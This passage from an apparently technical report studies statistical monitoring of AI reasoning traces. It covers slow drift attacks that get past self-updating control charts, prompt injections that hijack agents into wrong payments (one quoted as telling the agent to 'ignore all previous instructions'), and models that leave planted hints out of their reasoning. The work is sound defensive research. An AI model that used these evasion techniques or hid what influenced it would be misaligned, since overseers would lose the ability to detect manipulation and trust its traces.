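Slow attacks are a bigger problem if the baseline also moves. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) studied this in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, using groups of AI agents that ask one another questions and store the answers. Their monitor uses the agents' answers but not their reasoning. At each time step, it asks every agent a fixed set of questions, embeds the answers, reduces the state of the whole group to one number and plots that number on a Shewhart chart.

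Their main simulation had five agents, all running GPT-4o-mini, and 50 questions. The correct answers to ten questions changed over time, so healthy agents had to keep learning. The researchers first set fixed limits using steps 100 to 300. As the agents learned, the monitored number drifted outside these limits, setting off repeated false alarms. When they instead recalculated the limits from the latest 200 steps, the chart raised few alarms.

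Fixed baselines have caused the same problem elsewhere. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026), a study of simulated robots, a CUSUM detector had a false alarm rate above 95% on undisturbed robots because its input signal was never stable.

A self-updating baseline adapts to attacks as well as to learning. According to Helm and colleagues' detection-window lemma, the chart can detect a lasting shift in the average only while its reference window still contains some data from before the shift. Once the window contains only shifted data, the chart treats the new average as normal and alarms no more often than it did before the shift.

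The chart loses most of its sensitivity well before then. Suppose the window holds 200 steps and the average score jumps by three standard deviations. After 100 steps, half of the window is new, so the centre line has risen by 1.5 standard deviations. Mixing old and new data has also raised the window's standard deviation from 1 to 1.8. A typical new score is now only 0.8 of the window's standard deviations above the centre line.

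A CUSUM has the same problem if its reference also comes from recent data. It can add up small deviations while the shift enters the window, but only if some of them exceed the allowance.

#### Fast and slow attacks

Helm and colleagues then had one agent turn hostile at step 400 and answer a growing share of questions with a planted phrase, up to 75%. The chart raised several alarms in a row when this rise took ten steps, but when it took 800 steps, the limits moved along with the group and the chart raised few alarms. The other agents' accuracy partly recovered after the fast attack but settled at a lower level after the slow one.

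They repeated the comparison 100 times with the rise spread over 100 steps and over 800, using a simple program in place of the language model to save money. The 800-step attack raised fewer alarms at limits of two, three and five standard deviations, and at five it was almost indistinguishable from no attack.

In larger simulations, 100 hostile agents in a population of 100,000 got the planted phrase into the memories of 57% of the others without raising the alarm rate. The 57% figure somewhat overstates the harm, because an agent counted as contaminated if its memory contained the phrase at all. The chart did better in some other settings. With only 50 questions in circulation, a single hostile agent contaminated every other agent, but in groups of 1,000 or more it increased alarms by 40% to 80%.

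#### What the theorem proves

Helm and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a slow enough attack on a self-updating chart can move the group by any amount up to a ceiling, while the alarm rate stays as close as desired to its normal level. There must also be enough hostile agents for the outcome to be predictable. The proof assumes that:

- normal scores are independent and all follow the same continuous distribution;
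- extreme scores are very rare;
- the group's total movement is proportional to the expected number of hostile answers, up to some limit;
- this movement becomes more predictable as the number of hostile agents grows;
- the effect on the chart at each step shrinks as hostile answers become rarer.

They acknowledge that the first assumption fails in their simulations, but they expect the result to extend to some kinds of dependent data. They state the last three assumptions as conditions without deriving them from how agents behave.

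The researchers describe the result as a trade-off between learning and security, in which fixed limits flag legitimate change and self-updating limits let slow attacks through. They prove both failures, but not their claim that fixed limits detect hostile drift. A fixed Shewhart chart, for example, would rarely detect a shift of 0.2 standard deviations.

Their broader claim, that no monitor can allow for legitimate change and also detect every attacker, is a conjecture. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024) partly supports it by proving that each of the common detectors that compare two windows of data has changes that it cannot detect, whether the reference window is fixed, growing or sliding. It is also unknown whether the trade-off would persist for a monitor that could read reasoning traces, although Helm and colleagues expect it would.

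Having a person approve each baseline update would not contradict the conjecture, because the person has information the chart lacks, such as a record of model updates and new customers.

### Does looking normal cost the attacker anything?

None of these limits shows that an attacker can steer a model while keeping the change in its trace that small. Keeping the trace normal may make the model harder to steer.

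This is clearly true when the monitor measures the harm itself, as a monitor of trace length does for OverThink. In the earlier invented baseline, lookup questions averaged 500 tokens with a standard deviation of 150, so the three-sigma limit is 950 tokens. An attack that stays under this limit can add only about 450 tokens to an average trace, while OverThink added roughly 7,000 to some of o1's shortest traces.

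Industrial control systems provide similar evidence. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) studied attackers who know everything about the monitor and always stay below its threshold. Such an attack has to resemble plausible physical behaviour, which limits its effect. In a simulated power grid, one type of controller kept correcting the error a hidden attack introduced, so the attack had to shrink to nothing to stay hidden. It could still cause a temporary disturbance.

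The closest evidence from language models is in *Speedbumps* (2026), which examines attacks on speculative decoding. This technique speeds up text generation by having a small model draft tokens for a larger one to check. The attacks make the larger model accept fewer drafted tokens at a time, but they also disturb its output. When the researchers penalised changes to the output, most versions of the attack recovered 70% to 93% of the lost accuracy but lost 66% to 95% of their effect on drafting.

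That is a good test because it compares the same attack with and without the requirement to look normal. The opposing evidence is less direct. *AttackEval* (2026) found that more natural-looking prompt injections tended to succeed more often, with a correlation of about 0.71 against a strong defence but only 0.21 against a simple keyword filter. Part of this is unsurprising, since an attack has to get past the defence to succeed.

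*OpenRT* (2026) found no relationship between how well different jailbreaks worked and how natural their prompts looked, as measured by perplexity. One jailbreak with moderate perplexity succeeded 97.5% of the time, while one of the most natural-looking succeeded only 25% of the time. This is evidence against the idea that looking natural automatically makes a jailbreak less effective, but a comparison of different jailbreaks can't show how one jailbreak's success rate would change if its author made it look more natural.

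Both studies measured the prompt, but a natural-looking prompt can still produce unusual reasoning. Whether an attacker can also keep the reasoning normal depends partly on how well the model can control its own trace.

Keeping traces normal may barely limit an attacker who has certain goals. An attacker who wants a payment to go to a different account needs the model to change only one number, and the rest of the reasoning can stay the same. Urbina and colleagues make a similar distinction between physical attacks, which cause varying amounts of damage, and most attacks on information, which either succeed or fail. A fixed rule about who may be paid would protect against the payment attack better than a chart of trace statistics.

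### Several signals at once

An attacker who can keep one measurement normal may find it harder to keep several normal. The next table extends the 40-step example to more than one signal, with a false alarm rate of 4% and the same shift of 0.2 standard deviations in each signal that changes.

| Signals and how the attack affects them | Best possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| One signal, shifted | 31% |
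| Four independent signals, all shifted | 78% |
| Two signals with a correlation of 0.8, only one shifted | 64% |
| Two signals with a correlation of 0.8, both shifted the same way | 34% |

The third row is high because a chart such as Hotelling's T² can detect when an attack disturbs the usual relationship between the two signals. The fourth row is hardly better than using one signal because the two normally rise together.

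Including signals that the attack doesn't affect can also make a simple chart worse. If the attack shifts only one of four independent signals, a chart that adds all four equally catches just 13%. The best possible test would ignore the other three and still catch 31%, but the operator would have to know which signal the attack changes.

Urbina and colleagues tested correlated signals using records from a large water facility in the United States. Assuming the attacker had compromised only one of two closely related signals, the deviations they could hide were smaller under a model that used both signals than under a model of one signal alone. Urbina and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can make all the readings look right while driving the plant into a dangerous state.

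Surprisal, entropy, step length and embeddings all come from the text of the same reasoning trace, so one change in the reasoning can shift several of them together. Hidden states provide a different kind of information about the model.

*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) gives some reason to think that a model's internal activity is harder to disguise than its input. Injections hidden in plausible stories or role-play produced different internal patterns from direct attacks at every layer. But when the researchers intervened in a late layer using a pattern from cases where the model had resisted a direct attack, they reversed the outcome for 96.5% of the disguised injections. An average pattern from harmless prompts reversed 42.1%, and random noise reversed none. The researchers used this method to block attacks, not to detect them, and they describe injections in retrieved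 content, the main threat to agents, as a limit of the method.

Adding more monitors of the same kind is less promising. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) found that language models used as monitors make more similar judgements as they become more capable, so combining them helps less. Changing a monitor's prompt altered its detection rate more than threefold, while adding a monitor from a different model family did not improve detection. Pairing a language model with a statistical chart may work better, but no experiment has shown that the pair can detect an attacker who is trying to evade both.

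### Reporting the harm possible without an alarm

The usual way to evaluate a detector is to run the same attacks at every threshold and plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate. Urbina and colleagues explain why this fails against an adaptive attacker. If the operator lowers the threshold, the attacker switches to a weaker attack that stays below it. The detection rate is therefore zero at every threshold, even though lowering the threshold may have made the system much safer.

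They therefore propose instead plotting the average time between false alarms against the greatest harm per unit of time that an attacker can cause without triggering an alarm. If two monitors raise false alarms equally often, the better one permits less undetected harm.

In their experiments at a room-sized water treatment plant, a better model of the plant gave operators more time before a hidden attack could cause damage, though no model could prevent the damage indefinitely. The attack tried to make the water acidic enough to damage pipes and filters, at a pH below 5. A CUSUM based on a simple linear model of the plant detected every attack in the first round of tests. The researchers then switched to attacks designed to stay hidden. Such an attack could bring the pH below 5 in under three minutes against a more detailed linear model, but needed more than five minutes against the best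 nonlinear model.

In another part of the plant, the attacker tried to make a tank overflow. A test applied to each reading separately could prevent this only if its threshold was low enough to cause many false alarms. A CUSUM prevented it with an average of one false alarm every 170 minutes.

The earlier charts show why the CUSUM does better. If an attacker could set every score in a 40-step trace exactly, a one-sided Shewhart chart with a three-sigma limit would allow a total deviation of up to 3 × 40 = 120 standard deviations without an alarm. The CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would allow at most 5 + 0.5 × 40 = 25. The two charts have similar average run lengths on normal data, about 740 steps for the Shewhart chart and 940 for the CUSUM. In the plant, adding up evidence also limited hidden attacks more than checking each reading separately did.

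To use this measure for reasoning traces, the operator must first decide what counts as harm. For OverThink, it could be the number of extra tokens per trace. In the lookup example, raising the limit from three to five standard deviations would increase the number of extra tokens an attacker could add undetected from 450 to 750. For an agent that makes payments, the natural measure is the share of test tasks in which the attacker causes a wrong payment before any alarm.

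Suppose two payment monitors have the same false alarm rate. The first catches 95% of a fixed set of attacks and the second catches 80%. When testers adapt their attacks to each monitor, they complete a hidden payment in 60% of tasks against the first and 20% against the second. The second monitor is the better choice, even though it catches fewer of the fixed attacks.

The result will be less certain for a language model than for a water tank. Engineers can use an equation for the tank to calculate the worst hidden attack, but nobody can do this for a reasoning model. Testers can report only the worst attack they found, and a more skilled attacker might find a worse one. The report should therefore also state what the testers knew about the monitor, whether they could see its scores, and how many attempts they made.

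## Checking whether the trace shows what moved the model

A trace monitor covers only what the model wrote, and a model can act on something it never wrote down. Researchers usually treat this as a problem of faithfulness. Low faithfulness makes traces less reliable for learning why a model did something. Its effect on a control chart is less obvious, because the chart is used to detect statistical change rather than to explain the model's actions.

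### Faithful, monitorable and statistically different

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish two properties that people often confuse. Faithfulness concerns how the model's internal computation relates to its trace, while monitorability concerns how the trace and answer relate to a monitor's verdict. A behaviour is monitorable, for a given class of monitors, if a monitor in that class detects it more accurately than a simple baseline on unseen cases. They argue that evidence for one property doesn't establish the other, and they give an experiment in each direction.

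In the first experiment, open models analysed code for security flaws. Inside a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the researchers found a direction in the hidden states that tracked whether the trace identified a vulnerability. Removing that direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the stated reasoning contributed to the answer. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Although the jury had the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer, its grades were right only 42% of the time, below the 53% it would have scored by grading every analysis "correct".

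In the second, a false claim that an expert endorsed a wrong option changed the model's answers to factual questions. GPT-5.4 correctly sorted all 22 cases by whether the answer had changed. However, it had been told the correct answers, and a rule based only on the final answer did just as well, so the traces may have contributed nothing. Seven attempts to locate a compact mechanism inside the model failed, so the faithfulness of the traces remained unverified.

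A change monitor only requires that steering shift the distribution of whatever it measures enough to be detectable in the available data, so neither property has to hold in full.

An unfaithful trace can still show a statistical change. Suppose traces for a certain kind of question average 800 tokens, with a standard deviation of 150 (the numbers are invented). A planted remark leads the model to choose a wrong option, and the model writes a 1,400-token argument for it without mentioning the remark. A reader looking for the remark would not find it, but the trace is four standard deviations longer than average.

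Statistical monitoring can miss manipulation even when the trace is faithful. Suppose an agent writes 60 sentences, one of which explains that it is paying a new account because of an instruction in the invoice. Anyone who reads that sentence can tell what happened. But if it scores two standard deviations above normal and the other sentences are unaffected, the trace's average score rises by only 0.26 of the average's standard deviation. The CUSUM from the 12-step example gains 1.5 from the sentence and needs 5 for an alarm.

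Disclosure guarantees a difference between the text of steered and normal traces. If 70% of steered traces mention the planted text and 2% of normal traces contain something similar, a monitor that flags such mentions has a detection rate 68 percentage points above its false alarm rate. The total variation distance between the two distributions of full traces is therefore at least 0.68, but a chart of length or perplexity may show very little of this difference. Steering may still be detectable, even reliably, when no trace discloses it, because the traces can differ in other ways.

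Faithfulness matters again after an alarm, when an investigator reads the trace to find the cause. Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about oversight should list the links it depends on and mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed. By that standard, their second experiment supports using the monitor to flag similar changed answers, but not presenting the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer.

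### The planted-hint experiment

The usual test of faithfulness goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, Turpin and colleagues built sets of similar cases that differed in one biasing feature. The feature changed the answers, but none of the traces mentioned it.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues damaged the trace, for example by cutting it short or adding mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed. If it didn't, the model had probably not relied on the damaged part. Reliance varied considerably between tasks and was greatest on two sets of reasoning problems, AQuA and LogiQA, possibly because the models had trouble solving them without writing out their reasoning.

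These two tests can disagree. A hint can influence the trace, and the trace can determine the answer, without any sentence mentioning the hint.

The modern version of Turpin and colleagues' test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep the case if the model switches to the hinted option.
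4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The disclosure rate is the share of the kept cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, from April 2025, tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 disclosed six types of hint in their reasoning. The hints were an endorsement of an option, a supposed earlier answer by the model, a visual pattern, an answer in the question's metadata, leaked grading code and an answer obtained through unauthorised access. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude disclosed it 25% of the time and R1 39%. When reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints for reward, disclosure stayed below 2%.

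These figures come from Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), which extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine families. Young used 498 questions and versions of the same six hints, always pointing to a wrong option. The five text hints changed 10,276 answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace depended on the hint.

| Hint | Answers changed | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
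| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The number of parameters a model used explained almost none of this variation.

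#### How firm the disclosure rates are

For DeepSeek-R1, Young found a disclosure rate of 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young's hints were more explicit, which may explain some of the difference. The judge may also have used a broader definition of disclosure, and the provider may have updated the model. By contrast, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, replicated Anthropic's results with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to within the margin of error (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, 2025).

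The measured disclosure rate depends heavily on the judge, even when the traces are the same. Young also used a method that searched for keywords and sent doubtful cases to a panel of three models. Overall disclosure under this method was 82.6%. For the professor hint, the rate was 97.3%, compared with 53.9% when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under this method and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4.

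The main reason is probably that Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, whereas a keyword match counted any mention. The looser count may be more useful for detecting steering, because a monitor can detect a mention of planted text whether or not the judge thinks the model relied on it.

Some answers also change by chance. Suppose that 5% of answers change when a model sees the same question again, and that the new answers are spread evenly over the other three options. About 1.7% of hinted runs would then switch to the hinted option by chance. The "previous answer" hint changed only 11% of answers, so chance could account for about 15% of those changes, and in these cases there would be no influence from the hint for the trace to show. Young set the models' sampling temperature to zero, which reduces this problem, but ran each question only once without a hint.

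Customers who see only the final answer miss most acknowledgments of the hint. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the reasoning traces in Young's study acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the answers may have been too short to mention a hint, since the prompt asked the model to pick one option.

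Asking the model for an explanation afterwards doesn't solve this. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints directly into the reasoning of three models, which reliably changed their answers. In more than 90% of the cases with extreme hints, the models didn't acknowledge the inserted reasoning when asked to explain the changed answers. Napa and colleagues found that models barely notice edits to their own traces, which suggests that these models may not have known about the insertions.

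#### What an undisclosed hint does to the reasoning

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that sentences in a trace generally help the model do something, so a model may omit a hint because mentioning it doesn't help, without trying to conceal it. The essay also argues that the hint often affects the reasoning along the way, so an unfaithful trace is more than a justification invented after the decision. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly argues that a trace can leave out a hint and still be faithful, because incomplete reasoning isn't necessarily false.

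If hints affect reasoning in this way, they may change its statistics even when the trace doesn't mention them. Anthropic's study found that traces were longer when they didn't disclose the hint than when they did, which may reflect such an effect. Young found no consistent relationship between length and faithfulness, but compared models with different writing styles, so that finding doesn't contradict Anthropic's.

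None of these studies tested a chart, but Young's data would make such a test fairly easy. Young released the raw outputs, including the matching run without a hint for each question. Anyone could compute the ratio R for length or embedding distance, separately for traces that disclose the hint and traces that don't. If R is high in the second group, a chart can detect steering that a search for mentions of the hint would miss.

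### From a hint to an injected instruction

A planted hint and a prompt injection are both text in the input that changes what the model does. But a hint only has to change which of a few options the model picks, and the model can usually find an ordinary argument for any of them. An injection is typically meant to make the model do something outside the user's task, such as transfer money to a particular account. The account number can only have come from the planted text, and it will appear in the tool call even if the trace never mentions it.

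This makes injections easier to detect than hints in one respect, but attackers have more freedom than the designers of hint experiments because they can test many wordings and keep the one that produces the least visible reasoning. Young found that models disclosed hints that looked like rule-breaking more often than those that applied social pressure, so an injection posing as a normal message from the user might get less discussion than one that mentions hacking.

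Direct evidence on injections is limited. Jia and colleagues found that the reasoning discussed the injection in most hijacked banking runs. They also examined cases that their stronger monitors missed after 30% of the reasoning, when resampling showed that the agent was already set to comply. In 9 of 15 such cases on the banking and messaging tasks, the reasoning had not yet mentioned the injection.

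Weaker monitors often missed evidence that was in the traces. Halfway through the banking traces, both weaker monitors gave low scores to nine runs that would go on to comply with the injection, even though seven of the nine discussed it. Another trace included a question about whether the attacker's account was a different account or a typo. All three stronger monitors flagged that trace, but both weaker ones missed it.

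A trace can also describe planted text openly without treating it as suspicious. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reproduces reasoning from hijacked web agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was collecting restaurant reviews when it came across a fake policy announcement, and it reasoned that it had to accept the terms to see the rest of the page. DeepSeek's R1 explained a planted button as a way to reveal content. Another agent wrote no reasoning. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common each pattern is, but the first two traces are faithful in the ordinary sense because they state what the agent clicked and why. They resemble the reasoning of an agent dealing with a cookie banner, which is a problem both for monitors that read traces for meaning and for charts that track their statistics.

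*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* reports a similar split on a larger scale. Dong and colleagues examined the reasoning at 634 points where their probe had detected an injection. In the two most common failures, either the reasoning never mentioned the risk, or it identified the risk but the model acted on the injection anyway. When the reasoning included an effective defence, the attack failed 92.9% of the time.

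A further experiment tested whether the content of the trace affects the action. Whenever the probe detected an injection, the system started the model's reasoning with a short warning. On a difficult set of attacks, this cut the success rate against Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. Adding a warning to the system prompt only reduced it to 38.8%. At least for this model, text in the trace about an injection strongly affects what the agent does next.

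### Correct answers with invalid traces

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trace that leads to the right answer is reliable. They used iGSM, a synthetic set of school mathematics problems. For every problem, iGSM records which quantities each step should use, so a program can check the whole trace.

The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter model on valid traces for problems with up to 15 operations. On such problems, nearly all its correct answers had valid traces. On the hardest problems, with 23 operations, accuracy fell to 58%, and 31.6% of the correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of those invalid traces passed every check of format and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. For example, a step might add the number of manatees in a marsh when it should add the number of salivary glands in a manatee, and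 the sum would still be right if both numbers were 21.

These figures imply that about 18% of all traces on the hardest problems reached a correct answer through an invalid derivation. A monitor that flagged invalid steps would raise an alarm on all of them, even though nobody had attacked the model. The monitor therefore needs a baseline for validity at each level of difficulty, just as it does for length and entropy.

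The researchers trained a second model on traces in which they had shuffled 10% of the tokens. It never wrote a valid trace, but its accuracy on the hardest problems was 60%, slightly above the original model's. They trained a third model on traces that belonged to other problems. It answered 82% of problems in the training range correctly, but most problems in that range were short, and its accuracy was only about 20% on problems with 15 operations.

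Puduppully and colleagues separate validity from faithfulness. An invalid trace doesn't prove that the model did no useful reasoning, and their experiments don't measure what computation produced the answer. The models are also tiny and trained for one task. Even so, the shuffled traces illustrate how charting a trace differs from reading it. A person can't follow a scrambled derivation but could still use a chart to detect an attack that changed the pattern, if normal traces were consistently scrambled.

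### Detectors of unfaithful reasoning

An operator could instead use a detector that scores how likely each trace is to be faithful, and either discard the unfaithful traces or chart the scores. Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) examined how stable such detectors are in *SIFT*. They collected 14,996 traces from eight model families and four kinds of task, then altered them in ways that shouldn't affect faithfulness, such as paraphrasing or translation. A sound detector should give the same result for the original and altered traces.

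All the existing detectors lost at least 0.15 AUROC on new subjects, models or languages. One fell from 0.77 to 0.48, no better than guessing, when the language changed. This matters for detecting steering because an adversarial prompt may well produce reasoning unlike anything in the detector's training data.

More than 80% of the inconsistency came from random variation between repeated runs. The researchers had predicted that the alterations would have a much larger effect than they did. This suggests averaging repeated runs when charting a faithfulness score. Averaging four independent runs halves the standard deviation of the detector's own noise, which makes a real change easier to see.

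SIFT, the researchers' own detector, follows the model's hidden states across layers and reasoning steps. It was inconsistent 64% less often than the best alternative that used a single run, but an ensemble of four runs of a simpler detector scored 0.71 on the study's combined measure of robustness, against 0.72 for SIFT. The alterations caused more inconsistency in SIFT (0.074) than in one of the simpler detectors (0.050), so SIFT's advantage seems to come from less randomness. SIFT also declined to judge 51% of traces, which would leave about 510,000 a day without a verdict in the earlier service with a million traces a day.

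Mohammad and colleagues also prove a limit on detectors that only edit the trace or the prompt and observe how the answer changes. Such a detector cannot distinguish a trace that drives the answer from one that merely accompanies it if the answer responds to every edit in the same way in both cases.

### When the model has to write its reasoning down

The strongest reply to the hint experiments is that they use hints a model can follow without writing out any reasoning. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that justifies an answer from reasoning that computes it. A model can copy "the answer is C" from its input and then write any justification. But if the hint requires a calculation that the model can't do internally, the calculation has to appear in the trace. The argument for monitoring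 is that seriously harmful tasks will often be difficult enough to require written reasoning of this kind.

Emmons and colleagues tested the idea on Gemini models. In *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks* (2026), Dhoot repeated the test on 11 models from six families. A complex hint might say that the answer is the letter numbered (X + D) mod 4, where A = 0, B = 1 and so on. If X is 23 and D is 3, the result is 2, which means C. With simple hints, every model silently chose the hinted option more often than it chose that option without a hint. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it was at most about 5 points.

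That result has a less reassuring explanation too. As Dhoot points out, models may ignore complex hints because they can't decode them or don't bother, in which case the low rate says little about how openly they would reason if they did use them. Dhoot therefore also measured how much each model needs to write:

decode-necessity = accuracy at decoding the hint with reasoning − accuracy without it

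This depends on the model as well as the task. Most of the models had to write out their steps to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could do it internally. In every combination of model and task, models that followed a hint concealed it less than 30% of the time, even when they didn't need to write anything. Much of the disclosure is therefore a habit that training or an attacker could change.

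METR ran a larger test with difficult mathematics problems whose whole-number answers are hard to guess. The researchers kept problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten, then added one of 131 hints. If the model now got the answer right, it had almost certainly used the hint. In 21,272 runs where the model needed written reasoning to decode the hint, they found only three in which the trace might have left out both the main steps and any mention of the hint.

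METR's definition of faithfulness is deliberately loose. A trace counts as faithful if it shows the calculation, even if it gives a false source for it. In one invented example, the trace attributes the numbers to a dream. The loose definition is reasonable for monitoring, because a monitor can detect a calculation that has nothing to do with the problem. Under the stricter definition, which requires the trace to acknowledge the hint, models were not reliably faithful even with complex hints.

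The researchers also had OpenAI's o3 read the problem, the trace and the answer, without seeing the hint, and decide whether the model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a hint, with a false alarm rate of 3.8%. It still caught 99% when the hint was simple enough to use without any written reasoning. A trace that reaches the right answer to a very hard problem without deriving it looks suspicious, even if it doesn't mention a hint.

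This is the best evidence that an incomplete trace can be informative, but the comparison favoured the detector. The runs with hints used problems that the model couldn't solve, while the runs without hints used problems that it could, so the difference in difficulty may have helped o3. No run in the second group contained a hint that the model read and ignored, which is the case that makes injections hard to judge. A special prompt also made the models use hints much more often than usual. A 3.8% false alarm rate is also far too high for a service where attacks are rare.

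### Steering that needs little reasoning

The argument from necessity applies well to some attacks. OverThink works by making the model solve a long problem, so the attack fails without the reasoning. A jailbreak that asks for a complicated plan may also need many written steps. An attack that replaces one account number with another needs no written steps, because the model only has to copy the new number.

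Jia and colleagues measured how often agents followed banking injections with reasoning switched off and on, which gives a rough idea of whether the attack needs it:

| Agent | Followed the injection without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 94% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 6% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 66% |

The two Qwen models followed the injection more often when they wrote no reasoning. Since they don't need written reasoning to comply, their traces would reveal the attack only if they habitually write down what influences them. Nemotron rarely complied without reasoning, so its traces are more likely to contain the steps that led to the action. It may also simply be better at using tools when it can reason, including on the attacker's task.

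The wording of the injection also affects how much the outcome depends on the reasoning. With reasoning on, 66% of the variance in Qwen3-8B's banking outcomes was settled once the model had read an injection posing as a message from the user. That rose to 88% when the injection told the agent to ignore all previous instructions. Monitoring the length of the reasoning would hardly have revealed this difference, since the medians were 1,145 and 1,202 tokens.

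Even when an attack needs written reasoning, it may add too little text for a chart of trace length to detect. Decoding a hint like (X + D) mod 4 might take 60 tokens. If normal trace lengths for that task have a standard deviation of 300 tokens, the attack adds only 0.2 standard deviations. A monitor that reads the text can recognise the calculation as irrelevant to the user's request, so an attack's need for written reasoning helps this monitor much more than it helps a length chart.

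Operators who can switch reasoning off can run the same comparison on their own test attacks. If an attack succeeds just as often without reasoning, a fixed rule that checks the model's actions is a safer main defence than any monitor of the trace.

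## Checking whether newer models can still be monitored through their reasoning

An attack may need written reasoning on one model but not on another, so a monitor that works on one model can fail on its successor even if attackers change nothing. OpenAI, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) now test whether new models can still be monitored through their reasoning, and most of their results from the second half of 2026 suggest that traces are becoming less informative.

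### Necessity and habit

Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons to expect informative traces. A model may need to write out its reasoning because the task is too hard to do otherwise, or it may do so out of habit. Necessity is the stronger reason, but it ensures only that some of the reasoning appears in the trace, which could contain harmless working and leave out the part that matters. Habit is easier to lose. For example, a penalty on long traces during training could teach a model to skip important steps.

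They also listed developments that could make traces less informative. Reinforcement learning on a much larger scale could make the text less like ordinary language, because it rewards right answers however the model reaches them. Developers could change the trace by grading it directly, or unintentionally by grading the output. New architectures could let models do more of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of words.

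Researchers have since measured three things:

| Measurement | Method | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor performance | Run a monitor on test cases where the right verdict is known | Monitorability itself, for those cases |
| Control over the trace | Tell the model how to write its reasoning and count the traces that comply | A proxy: whether the model could disguise its reasoning |
| Ability without written steps | Find the hardest problems the model solves with no trace | A proxy: whether the model could leave its reasoning out |

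### Testing the monitor itself

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. Some are intervention tests, which resemble the planted-hint experiments. Researchers change the model's input, and the monitor has to find evidence in the trace of why the behaviour changed. In process tests, a problem has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In outcome tests, the monitor has to predict a property of the output that researchers can check separately, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

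*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets and code for the score, called g-mean². G-mean² is the detection rate multiplied by the share of negative cases that the monitor correctly passes. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores at most 0.25.

The score gives both kinds of error equal weight, which makes it a poor measure when attacks are rare. A monitor with 80% detection and 1% false alarms scores 0.79, while one with 90% detection and 10% false alarms scores 0.81. In the earlier example of a service with a million traces a day, the second monitor would catch ten more attacks a day but raise about 90,000 more false alarms.

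OpenAI found that monitors did substantially better in almost every setting with the reasoning trace than with only actions and outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. The clearest exception was a test of whether a model was adjusting its answer to please the user, where monitors did very badly. This fits Young's finding that models acknowledged hints less often when the hints applied social pressure.

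OpenAI also trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold. At the same level of ability, a small model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a large model that reasoned briefly. Choosing the small model means using more computing time and losing a little ability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. However, OpenAI trained each size only once, and one of the models didn't fit the trend, so chance may explain part of the pattern.

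The longer traces would also make it easier for a control chart to detect steering. In the earlier example of a shift of 0.2 standard deviations over 40 independent steps, the best possible test caught 31% of steered traces at a 4% false alarm rate. With the same shift and false alarm rate over 80 steps, it would catch about 52%.

### Control over the trace

OpenAI's March 2026 follow-up, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, tested whether models can change how they reason when told to. The researchers took problems from five established benchmarks and added an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain keywords or end each sentence with a given word. They gave the resulting tasks, more than 13,000 in total, to 13 reasoning models.

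The share of traces that followed the instruction ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% across the frontier models. The models usually understood what to do, and many traces included a remark that the model was breaking the instruction, but it kept breaking it. Telling models they were being monitored raised compliance only slightly. An automated search for better prompts raised compliance on the instructions used in the search, but the gains transferred poorly to new kinds of instruction.

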